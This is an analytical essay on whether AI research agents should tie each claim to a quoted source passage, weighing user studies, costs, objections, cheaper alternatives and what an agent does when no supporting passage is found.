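Such a check is also expensive, at about $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowers the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy falls to 76.3%. A sensible compromise would be to use a support judge for every claim and the wider search only for the few conclusions that a decision depends on.

A checker that searches more widely still depends on its sources, because it reads the same web as the agent, and some of what it finds may be deliberately false. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, found that research agents often adopt a false conclusion when a credible-looking source supports it. Binding a claim to a quotation does not help here, because an exact quotation from a false page can fully support the false claim.

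### Checks on the source itself

Several further checks address the quality of the source, and each covers a weakness that a quotation leaves open.

One way to check whether a quoted claim is true is to look for independent corroboration. Suppose each of two sources has a 10% chance of being wrong about a figure. If they obtained it separately, the chance that both are wrong is 1%, and the chance that both give the same wrong figure is lower still. If one copied the other, the second source adds almost nothing. The checker therefore has to find out where each page got its information, and count ten news articles based on the same press release as one source.

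Tracing a claim to its primary source often settles whether the sources are independent, and may also reveal conditions that later accounts dropped. The checker can look for a correction, a retraction or a newer edition at the same time. The binding record already stores the date the agent read the page. It should also store the publication date, because a page opened today may describe what was known ten years ago.

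A reliable and current source may also be the wrong one for the question. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal research reports, grades each citation on whether the source exists, whether the report represents it faithfully, and whether it applies to the point being made. An accurately quoted law is of little use if it governs a different kind of case. The benchmark's automatic grades agreed well with an expert's (a kappa of 0.82), which suggests that software can help check more than whether the words match.

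The agent should also search for sources that disagree, because no check on a single page would reveal that five better studies found the opposite. Singha Roy and colleagues used a "skeptic agent" to detect overstated conclusions. It does part of this job, but it searches only the documents that the report already cites, and it would have to search beyond them to catch one-sided selection of sources.

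Zhu and colleagues tested instructions to corroborate important claims, prefer primary sources, and qualify or leave out claims with weak or outdated evidence. The instructions reduced the adoption of false conclusions but did not end it. When the evidence remains thin, the agent can at least disclose that in the report. If the only account of the invented drug trial were a press release from the drug's manufacturer, the sentence should begin "According to the manufacturer".

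## Whether every claim should need a quoted passage

The case for requiring quotations has four premises:

1. Many cited claims lack support in the sources they cite.
2. Readers seldom open the links, so they miss most of these errors.
3. A passage shown beside the claim makes checking cheap and errors visible.
4. Finding and storing the passages costs less than the errors they prevent.

If all four hold, a research agent should bind every claim to a quoted passage or mark it as unbound.

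The first two premises are safe to assume. In most tests, at least one citation in ten failed, and in ordinary browsing only about 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary led to a click on a cited source. Several experiments provide evidence on the third premise, which is about what people do when shown a passage. The fourth depends on how much harm an error would do, which varies with the claim and the reader.

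### Passages against explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, ran the most direct test of the third premise. They asked 162 people in the United States to judge facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each article came with five answers, such as the study's location and its main finding. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

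Each of the three groups of 54 participants had a different kind of help. One had the full article as a PDF. Another had the three paragraphs from it whose words best matched the answer, according to a standard search formula. The last had a language model's explanation of the answer.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
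| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct answers accepted (calculated) | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

The last two rows are calculated from the two above them. If people accept a share h of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, they accept 0.7h + 0.3f of all answers and judge 0.7h + 0.3(1 − f) correctly. For the explanation group, f is 0.595, so they caught only about 40% of the wrong answers. The calculation is approximate because the 30% share of wrong answers is an average, but Irons and colleagues also found that this group did significantly worse on wrong answers than either of the others.

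Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, partly because most of the answers were correct. People with explanations accepted nearly every answer, which gives high accuracy when nearly all of them are right. If half the answers had been wrong and people had judged them in the same way, accuracy would have been about 69% with explanations and 82% with passages.

Passages therefore cut the time by 28% with no clear loss of accuracy. Their drawback was that people rejected more of the correct answers.

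The comparison is a little unfair to explanations. The researchers told the model to justify the answer, but they told participants that a different AI would check it and explain whether it was correct. For some wrong answers, the model explained the mistake anyway. A model told to look for faults would probably mislead people less.

The advantage of passages was also less clear for complex answers. For single facts, such as a location, all three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the full article did significantly better than people with explanations. They also scored higher than people with passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People with passages accepted fewer of these answers than people with the article, perhaps because they rejected answers that three paragraphs could not confirm. This analysis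 was exploratory, but the result is plausible because a summary of a whole article may rest on sentences that no short extract includes. A research agent's main conclusions are usually this complex, so readers still need a way to reach the full page.

The experiment probably overstates how much passages help, for two reasons. The wrong answers were often obvious, such as "Alberta, Canada" for a study in Scotland, whereas a dropped condition or an exaggerated recommendation would be harder to spot. The researchers also excluded articles for which participants had hardly opened the supporting information, so the results show how well people check claims when they look at that information but not how often they would look.

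### When highlights mislead

Making a check faster can also make it worse. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models tag the key facts in a question and tag the same facts where they reappeared in the answer, so that software could colour them. These highlights point back to the question rather than to a web page, but readers similarly have to trace a statement to the words behind it.

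Sixty-three students each judged ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions, with or without highlights. They had at most two minutes per answer, and half the answers in the pool were wrong.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Correct answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

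Highlights reduced the time taken by 24%, but students who saw them were barely better than chance at spotting a wrong answer. Scores varied widely between students. A rough calculation from that spread suggests that the 17-point loss on wrong answers is larger than chance would explain, while the 6-point gain on correct ones could easily be due to chance.

If we take both figures at face value, highlights improve overall accuracy only when fewer than about 25% of the answers are wrong (5.66 / (5.66 + 17.38) = 0.246). Nguyen and colleagues expect a net gain in practice because models are usually right. That assumption is less safe for citations, since between 23% and 61% of them failed in the sentence-level tests of commercial models. Missing an error may also do more harm than doubting a correct answer, which would lower the threshold.

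Passages made people more sceptical in one experiment, while highlights made them less sceptical in the other. The tasks differed in many ways, but how the evidence was chosen may explain part of the difference. A search formula picked the passages because they shared words with the answer, whether or not they agreed with it. The highlights came from the model that had written the answer, and even a wrong answer can contain many real facts from the question. A research agent's quotation partly resembles both, since the words come from the source but the agent picks them because they seem to support its claim. Neither experiment tested quotations chosen this way.

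### Evidence one click away

The third premise also assumes that people will look at evidence if it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI system's verdict of true or false. Half the verdicts were wrong. Two evidence documents were on the same screen, and participants could click to read them. Participants then chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

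Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. In the earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked links to outside pages only 10% to 28% of the time. Putting the evidence on the same screen probably explains some of this difference, but the task may explain a good deal too. In a trial run, people had read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers redesigned the task to make participants evaluate the AI's verdict. People asked to evaluate a verdict have more reason to open the evidence than people reading a report for their own purposes.

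With the evidence at hand, participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts but still 35.7% of the wrong ones. They could therefore tell the two apart, though far from perfectly.

Some participants also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty. Only 55% to 57% of them opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who saw no explanation. Yet they were not significantly more likely to use a wrong verdict. Explanations may therefore be less harmful when they quote the evidence and readers can compare the explanation with it. The explanation group in the CSIRO experiment could not make that comparison.

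A more elaborate display can help people understand a disputed claim. In *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), readers clicked on a sentence in an AI answer to split it into claims. They then saw excerpts from the cited papers, sorted by whether they supported or contradicted each claim. Another click opened the paper at the excerpt. If the excerpt cited another study, readers could expand it to see passages from that study.

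Fifteen students, mostly doctoral and medical, spent ten minutes examining one claim with this system and ten minutes examining another with ChatDOC, a commercial tool for asking questions about documents, loaded with the same papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory to reflect the evidence, and a grader who did not know which tool they had used graded the results. The average grade was 4.00 with this system and 2.87 with ChatDOC. Claims rewritten after using this system were also more specific and more often correct. Eight rewritten claims used evidence on both sides, and participants wrote six of those after using this system.

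Participants also recognised more of the evidence afterwards, identifying 51.3% of test items compared with 17.3%. This second result is weak because Kambhamettu and colleagues picked the test items from the excerpts in their own system, a bias they acknowledge. The grades are better evidence, but they come from a small group of experienced readers who had ten minutes to study a single claim. Few people will give each of sixty claims that much attention. The experiment also tested the whole display at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the quotations.

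Source indicators that readers can't inspect do much less. Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and came with no indicator, one of three displays of the system's confidence, a row of source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63, even though the wrong answer about the drug gave five times the usual starting dose. The indicators had small effects on trust and overall impressions, which disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

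This experiment did not test passages, because participants saw screenshots and could not open the sources. But the researchers also interviewed eight chatbot users, who preferred excerpts to links alone because excerpts took less effort to check and could expose invented claims. One liked seeing "exactly which part was taken from the source". The preferences of eight people are weak evidence, but they are consistent with what the other experiments found about effort.

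The third premise is therefore about half established. Passages make checking easier, and readers can use them to catch plain errors. It is much less certain that ordinary readers of long reports would look at them, or would notice a subtle error in a passage the agent had chosen.

### What an error costs

The fourth premise does not depend entirely on readers, because an agent that must find a passage for each claim will catch some of its own errors before anyone sees the report.

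A rough calculation shows how much that might be worth. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a support judge, that 30% of a draft's claims lack support and that the check reduces this to 6.7%. If relying on an unsupported claim wastes 20 minutes on average, the check saves each reader 0.233 × 20, or about 4.7 minutes per claim. At $30 an hour, that time is worth $2.33. For comparison, DeepFact-Eval's search of the wider literature cost $1.16 per claim, and matching a claim to a page the agent has already saved should cost much less.

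But if an unsupported claim wastes only one minute, the saving falls to about 12 cents, and the requirement might not save a single reader enough to cover its cost. These inputs are all assumptions, and the calculation omits the supported claims that the judge wrongly flags, which the agent may then delete. Still, it suggests the fourth premise is easy to defend for a report on drug doses that a hundred people will read, but hard to defend for one person's idle question about a film.

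### Objections to the requirement

A quotation may falsely reassure readers because it looks like proof. The experiment with highlights shows that people can mistake visible links to the evidence for a sound conclusion. One remedy is to use the support judge only to reject bad pairs, without printing its approval beside the claim, so that readers see the evidence without a verdict. Showing contrary passages along with supporting ones should also help, as it seems to have done in *Attribution Gradients*. These remedies are reasonable guesses from the experiments, but they would not remove the problem entirely. A developer should measure whether readers of its reports catch more wrong claims with passages than without, instead of asking whether readers like the passages.

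An agent may also quote a passage out of context. Warren and colleagues warn in their fact-checking study that selective quotation could be highly persuasive, and that readers may be less alert to it when the documents are long. But a bare link has the same weakness, and it gives the reader no starting point. The remedy is to show the sentences around the quotation and let the reader open the saved page at that point. Participants in the test of *Attribution Gradients* opened excerpts in their original papers a median of 20 times, and six of them clearly went on to read other parts of a paper. Showing context doesn't help with pages the agent never cited. Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that if the original answer relied on one-sided sources, their display will have the same bias.

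Some claims have no single passage behind them, but they can still be tied to quotations, because a binding record can hold several passages and the reasoning that connects them. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) gives the example of a question about whether the directors of two films come from the same country. No source compares them. One quotation identifies the first director as Argentine, another identifies the second as British, and two more establish who directed which film. Together they support the answer "no", and a reader can check each step.

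Claims about data need evidence other than a quoted passage. If a journalist writes that rents rose fastest in the north, the evidence may be a table with thousands of rows. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) describes a browser extension that lets readers test such statements against the dataset. Among 22 participants, some started with the AI's verdict and confirmed it by hand, some started by hand, and others did both at once. They mostly used charts to check the AI's conclusions. An agent could link such a claim to the relevant rows, the calculation and a chart, just as it would link a claim about a text to a quotation.

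Quotations can also make a report long and tedious. Worledge and colleagues had crowd workers rate seven systems' answers to 480 questions. Answers that consisted mostly of quotations were the quickest to verify. Rewording the quotations added over 40% to the verification time, and some of the most freely worded answers took three times as long. But the workers rated the freer answers as more fluent and more useful. When asked how often a diabetic should check their blood sugar, the quoting system replied with nine quotations, including several on how to use the meter.

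This objection is strong against reports that consist of quotations, but much weaker against reports that tie their own sentences to quotations. One of the systems wrote in its own words and tied each sentence to quotations that entailed it. The workers found its answers more useful than the quoted ones, and nearly all of its citations were relevant. Checking them took longer than checking pure quotation because the reader had to compare two wordings. The extra time seems worthwhile for a readable report, especially if the quotations stay hidden until the reader asks for them.

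The extra computing is a more practical problem. The *Attribution Gradients* prototype used GPT-5.1 at every stage and was too slow for existing answer engines. The researchers accepted this because they wanted to find out how useful the design could be at its best. Speed matters less for a research agent, since people expect to wait for a report, and simple binding takes less work than searching every paper for evidence on both sides. But the developer pays for every check, while most of the benefit goes to readers who may never learn that there was an error to avoid.

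The requirement might also make agents refuse to answer more often. In the tests of FullCite, enforcing quotations raised the refusal rate on one dataset from 0.2% to over 40%. Even without refusals, a report could end up containing only statements that somebody has already made. People use research agents partly to connect findings that no single author has connected, and a strict quotation rule would penalise the sentences that do this. This is the best argument against requiring a quotation for every claim, and it is why the proposal also lets an agent mark a sentence as its own inference instead of quoting a source.

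Finally, the source may be behind a paywall. When Kambhamettu and colleagues tried to collect the studies their excerpts cited, they obtained 74.5% of them, even after looking up the missing ones by hand. If an agent has read only the abstract, it should quote the abstract and say that it saw nothing more. An agent that has read none of the source has no basis for citing it. The problem is harder when the agent can read an article through a subscription but the reader cannot. The quotation is then more valuable than usual, because it may be the only part of the article the reader ever sees, but the reader cannot check its context. Copyright may prevent the developer from sharing the saved copy, but an independent auditor with access to the article could check such quotations on readers' behalf.

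### Three cheaper alternatives

A developer could reasonably run the whole check and show readers only the finished report. Most readers don't open sources, so the check helps them mainly by removing errors before publication. Hiding it also keeps the page uncluttered and avoids false reassurance, since readers don't see the results.

This alternative is weak because it saves so little. The support judge needs a passage to check each claim, so the most demanding part of binding is already done, and storing a few dozen words takes almost no space. Discarding the passages leaves readers dependent on a judge that misses some errors, with no quick way to find the ones it missed. Readers also have to trust the developer, since its reports would look the same whether it checked every claim or none.

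Another alternative is to audit a sample of claims. If an auditor takes 200 claims at random from an agent's reports and finds 20 unsupported, the true rate of unsupported claims is probably between about 6% and 15%. Publishing that rate would be an easy way to correct the impressions of readers who never open a source. An audit by people also avoids relying on one model to judge another, and comparing audits over time would show whether a new version of the agent is worse.

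An audit does not show which claims are wrong, however. If six of a report's 60 claims are unsupported and an editor checks ten claims at random, there is a 32% chance that the editor finds none of the six. Audits are therefore good for choosing an agent but not for deciding whether to trust a particular sentence. Binding also makes audits faster, because auditors have the passage in front of them.

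The most attractive alternative is to require quotations only for important claims. This follows from the earlier model of when a check is worthwhile, since a rule that treats a drug dose and a film's release date alike puts most of its effort into claims few people care about. It also fits people's preferences. In a survey of 200 people, Worledge and colleagues found that users preferred search engines for high-stakes questions, where they wanted to see the sources, and chatbots without citations for lower-stakes research. The researchers conclude that no single balance between quotation and free writing suits every use. In a separate survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for role-play, entertainment or games.

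Deciding which claims are important is difficult because the agent doesn't know what the reader will do with the report. The number of patients in a trial is background to one reader, while another may need it to decide whether the trial was large enough to matter. A model that ranks its own claims may also rank some as minor because it found little to write about them, and those claims most need checking.

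It is better to tie every checkable claim to a passage but vary which passages the reader sees at first. The agent could print the passage under each main conclusion, dose or price, and keep the others behind a click. It could also check the important claims more thoroughly, with a second judge or a search for contrary evidence. This keeps the page readable, which is the main advantage of selective quotation, and if the agent misjudges a claim's importance, the reader can still see the passage with one click. For casual questions, even the simplest version of this may not be worthwhile, and a developer could reasonably offer an answer without tied passages if it is clearly marked.

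### When the agent finds no passage

A claim without a supporting passage may be false, it may be true but the agent searched badly, or it may come from the agent's own reasoning. Each case calls for a different response, so the agent needs a fixed order in which to try the responses.

The agent should first search again, starting with the pages it has already saved and then trying new search terms. It should also look for evidence against the claim, and stop after two or three attempts to limit the risk that the judge approves a bad match.

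If the best passage supports only part of the claim, the agent should narrow the claim to that part. Suppose a draft states that hospitals now widely use the invented drug, and the only relevant passage reports that one hospital gave it to 60 patients. The agent can write that one hospital has given it to 60 patients. Adding "reportedly" or "may" to the original sentence would not be enough, because the reader still wouldn't know what the evidence is.

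Some claims have no passage because the agent worked them out. These can stay if the agent labels them as inferences and lists what went into them. Suppose another page gives the cost of treating a relapse as £4,000. The agent could then write:

> Treating 100 patients would save about £48,000 in relapse costs. (Inference: 12 fewer relapses [3] at £4,000 each [7]. Assumes that every patient completes the course. Excludes the price of the drug.)

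Both inputs have their own quotations, so a reader can check them, repeat the multiplication and object to the assumption. The label turns an unsupported claim into an argument, and it makes a weak inference easier to recognise because the agent has to write down an assumption it could otherwise have left out. If the agent cannot list the inputs, it is probably relying on memory, and the sentence should not have the label.

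*From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) describes a precedent for this marking, an earlier system called InkSync that highlights text where a language model appears to have introduced new information and prompts the user to verify it. The paper also argues for showing readers how a supported claim relates to its source, not only whether it has support. A research agent could apply both ideas by labelling quotations, paraphrases, calculations and inferences separately.

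When Warren and colleagues asked chatbot users what a confidence score meant, some took it as the chance that the answer was right and others as the share of the answer that matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked. "Low confidence" is therefore a poor label for an unbound claim. "No source found" and "inference from [3] and [7]" are harder to misread. A reader may also take the absence of a warning on a bound claim as a guarantee, so showing the passage itself is safer than showing a tick.

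If none of this works, the agent should usually drop the claim. Harmless background can stay with the label "no source found", but a dose, a price or an accusation against a named person should not, because readers may act on it or repeat it without the label. Dropping a claim can also mislead readers if it leaves a question unanswered without explanation. If a reader asked whether the drug improves survival, the agent should say that it looked for a trial designed to test this and found none, and should say where and when it searched.
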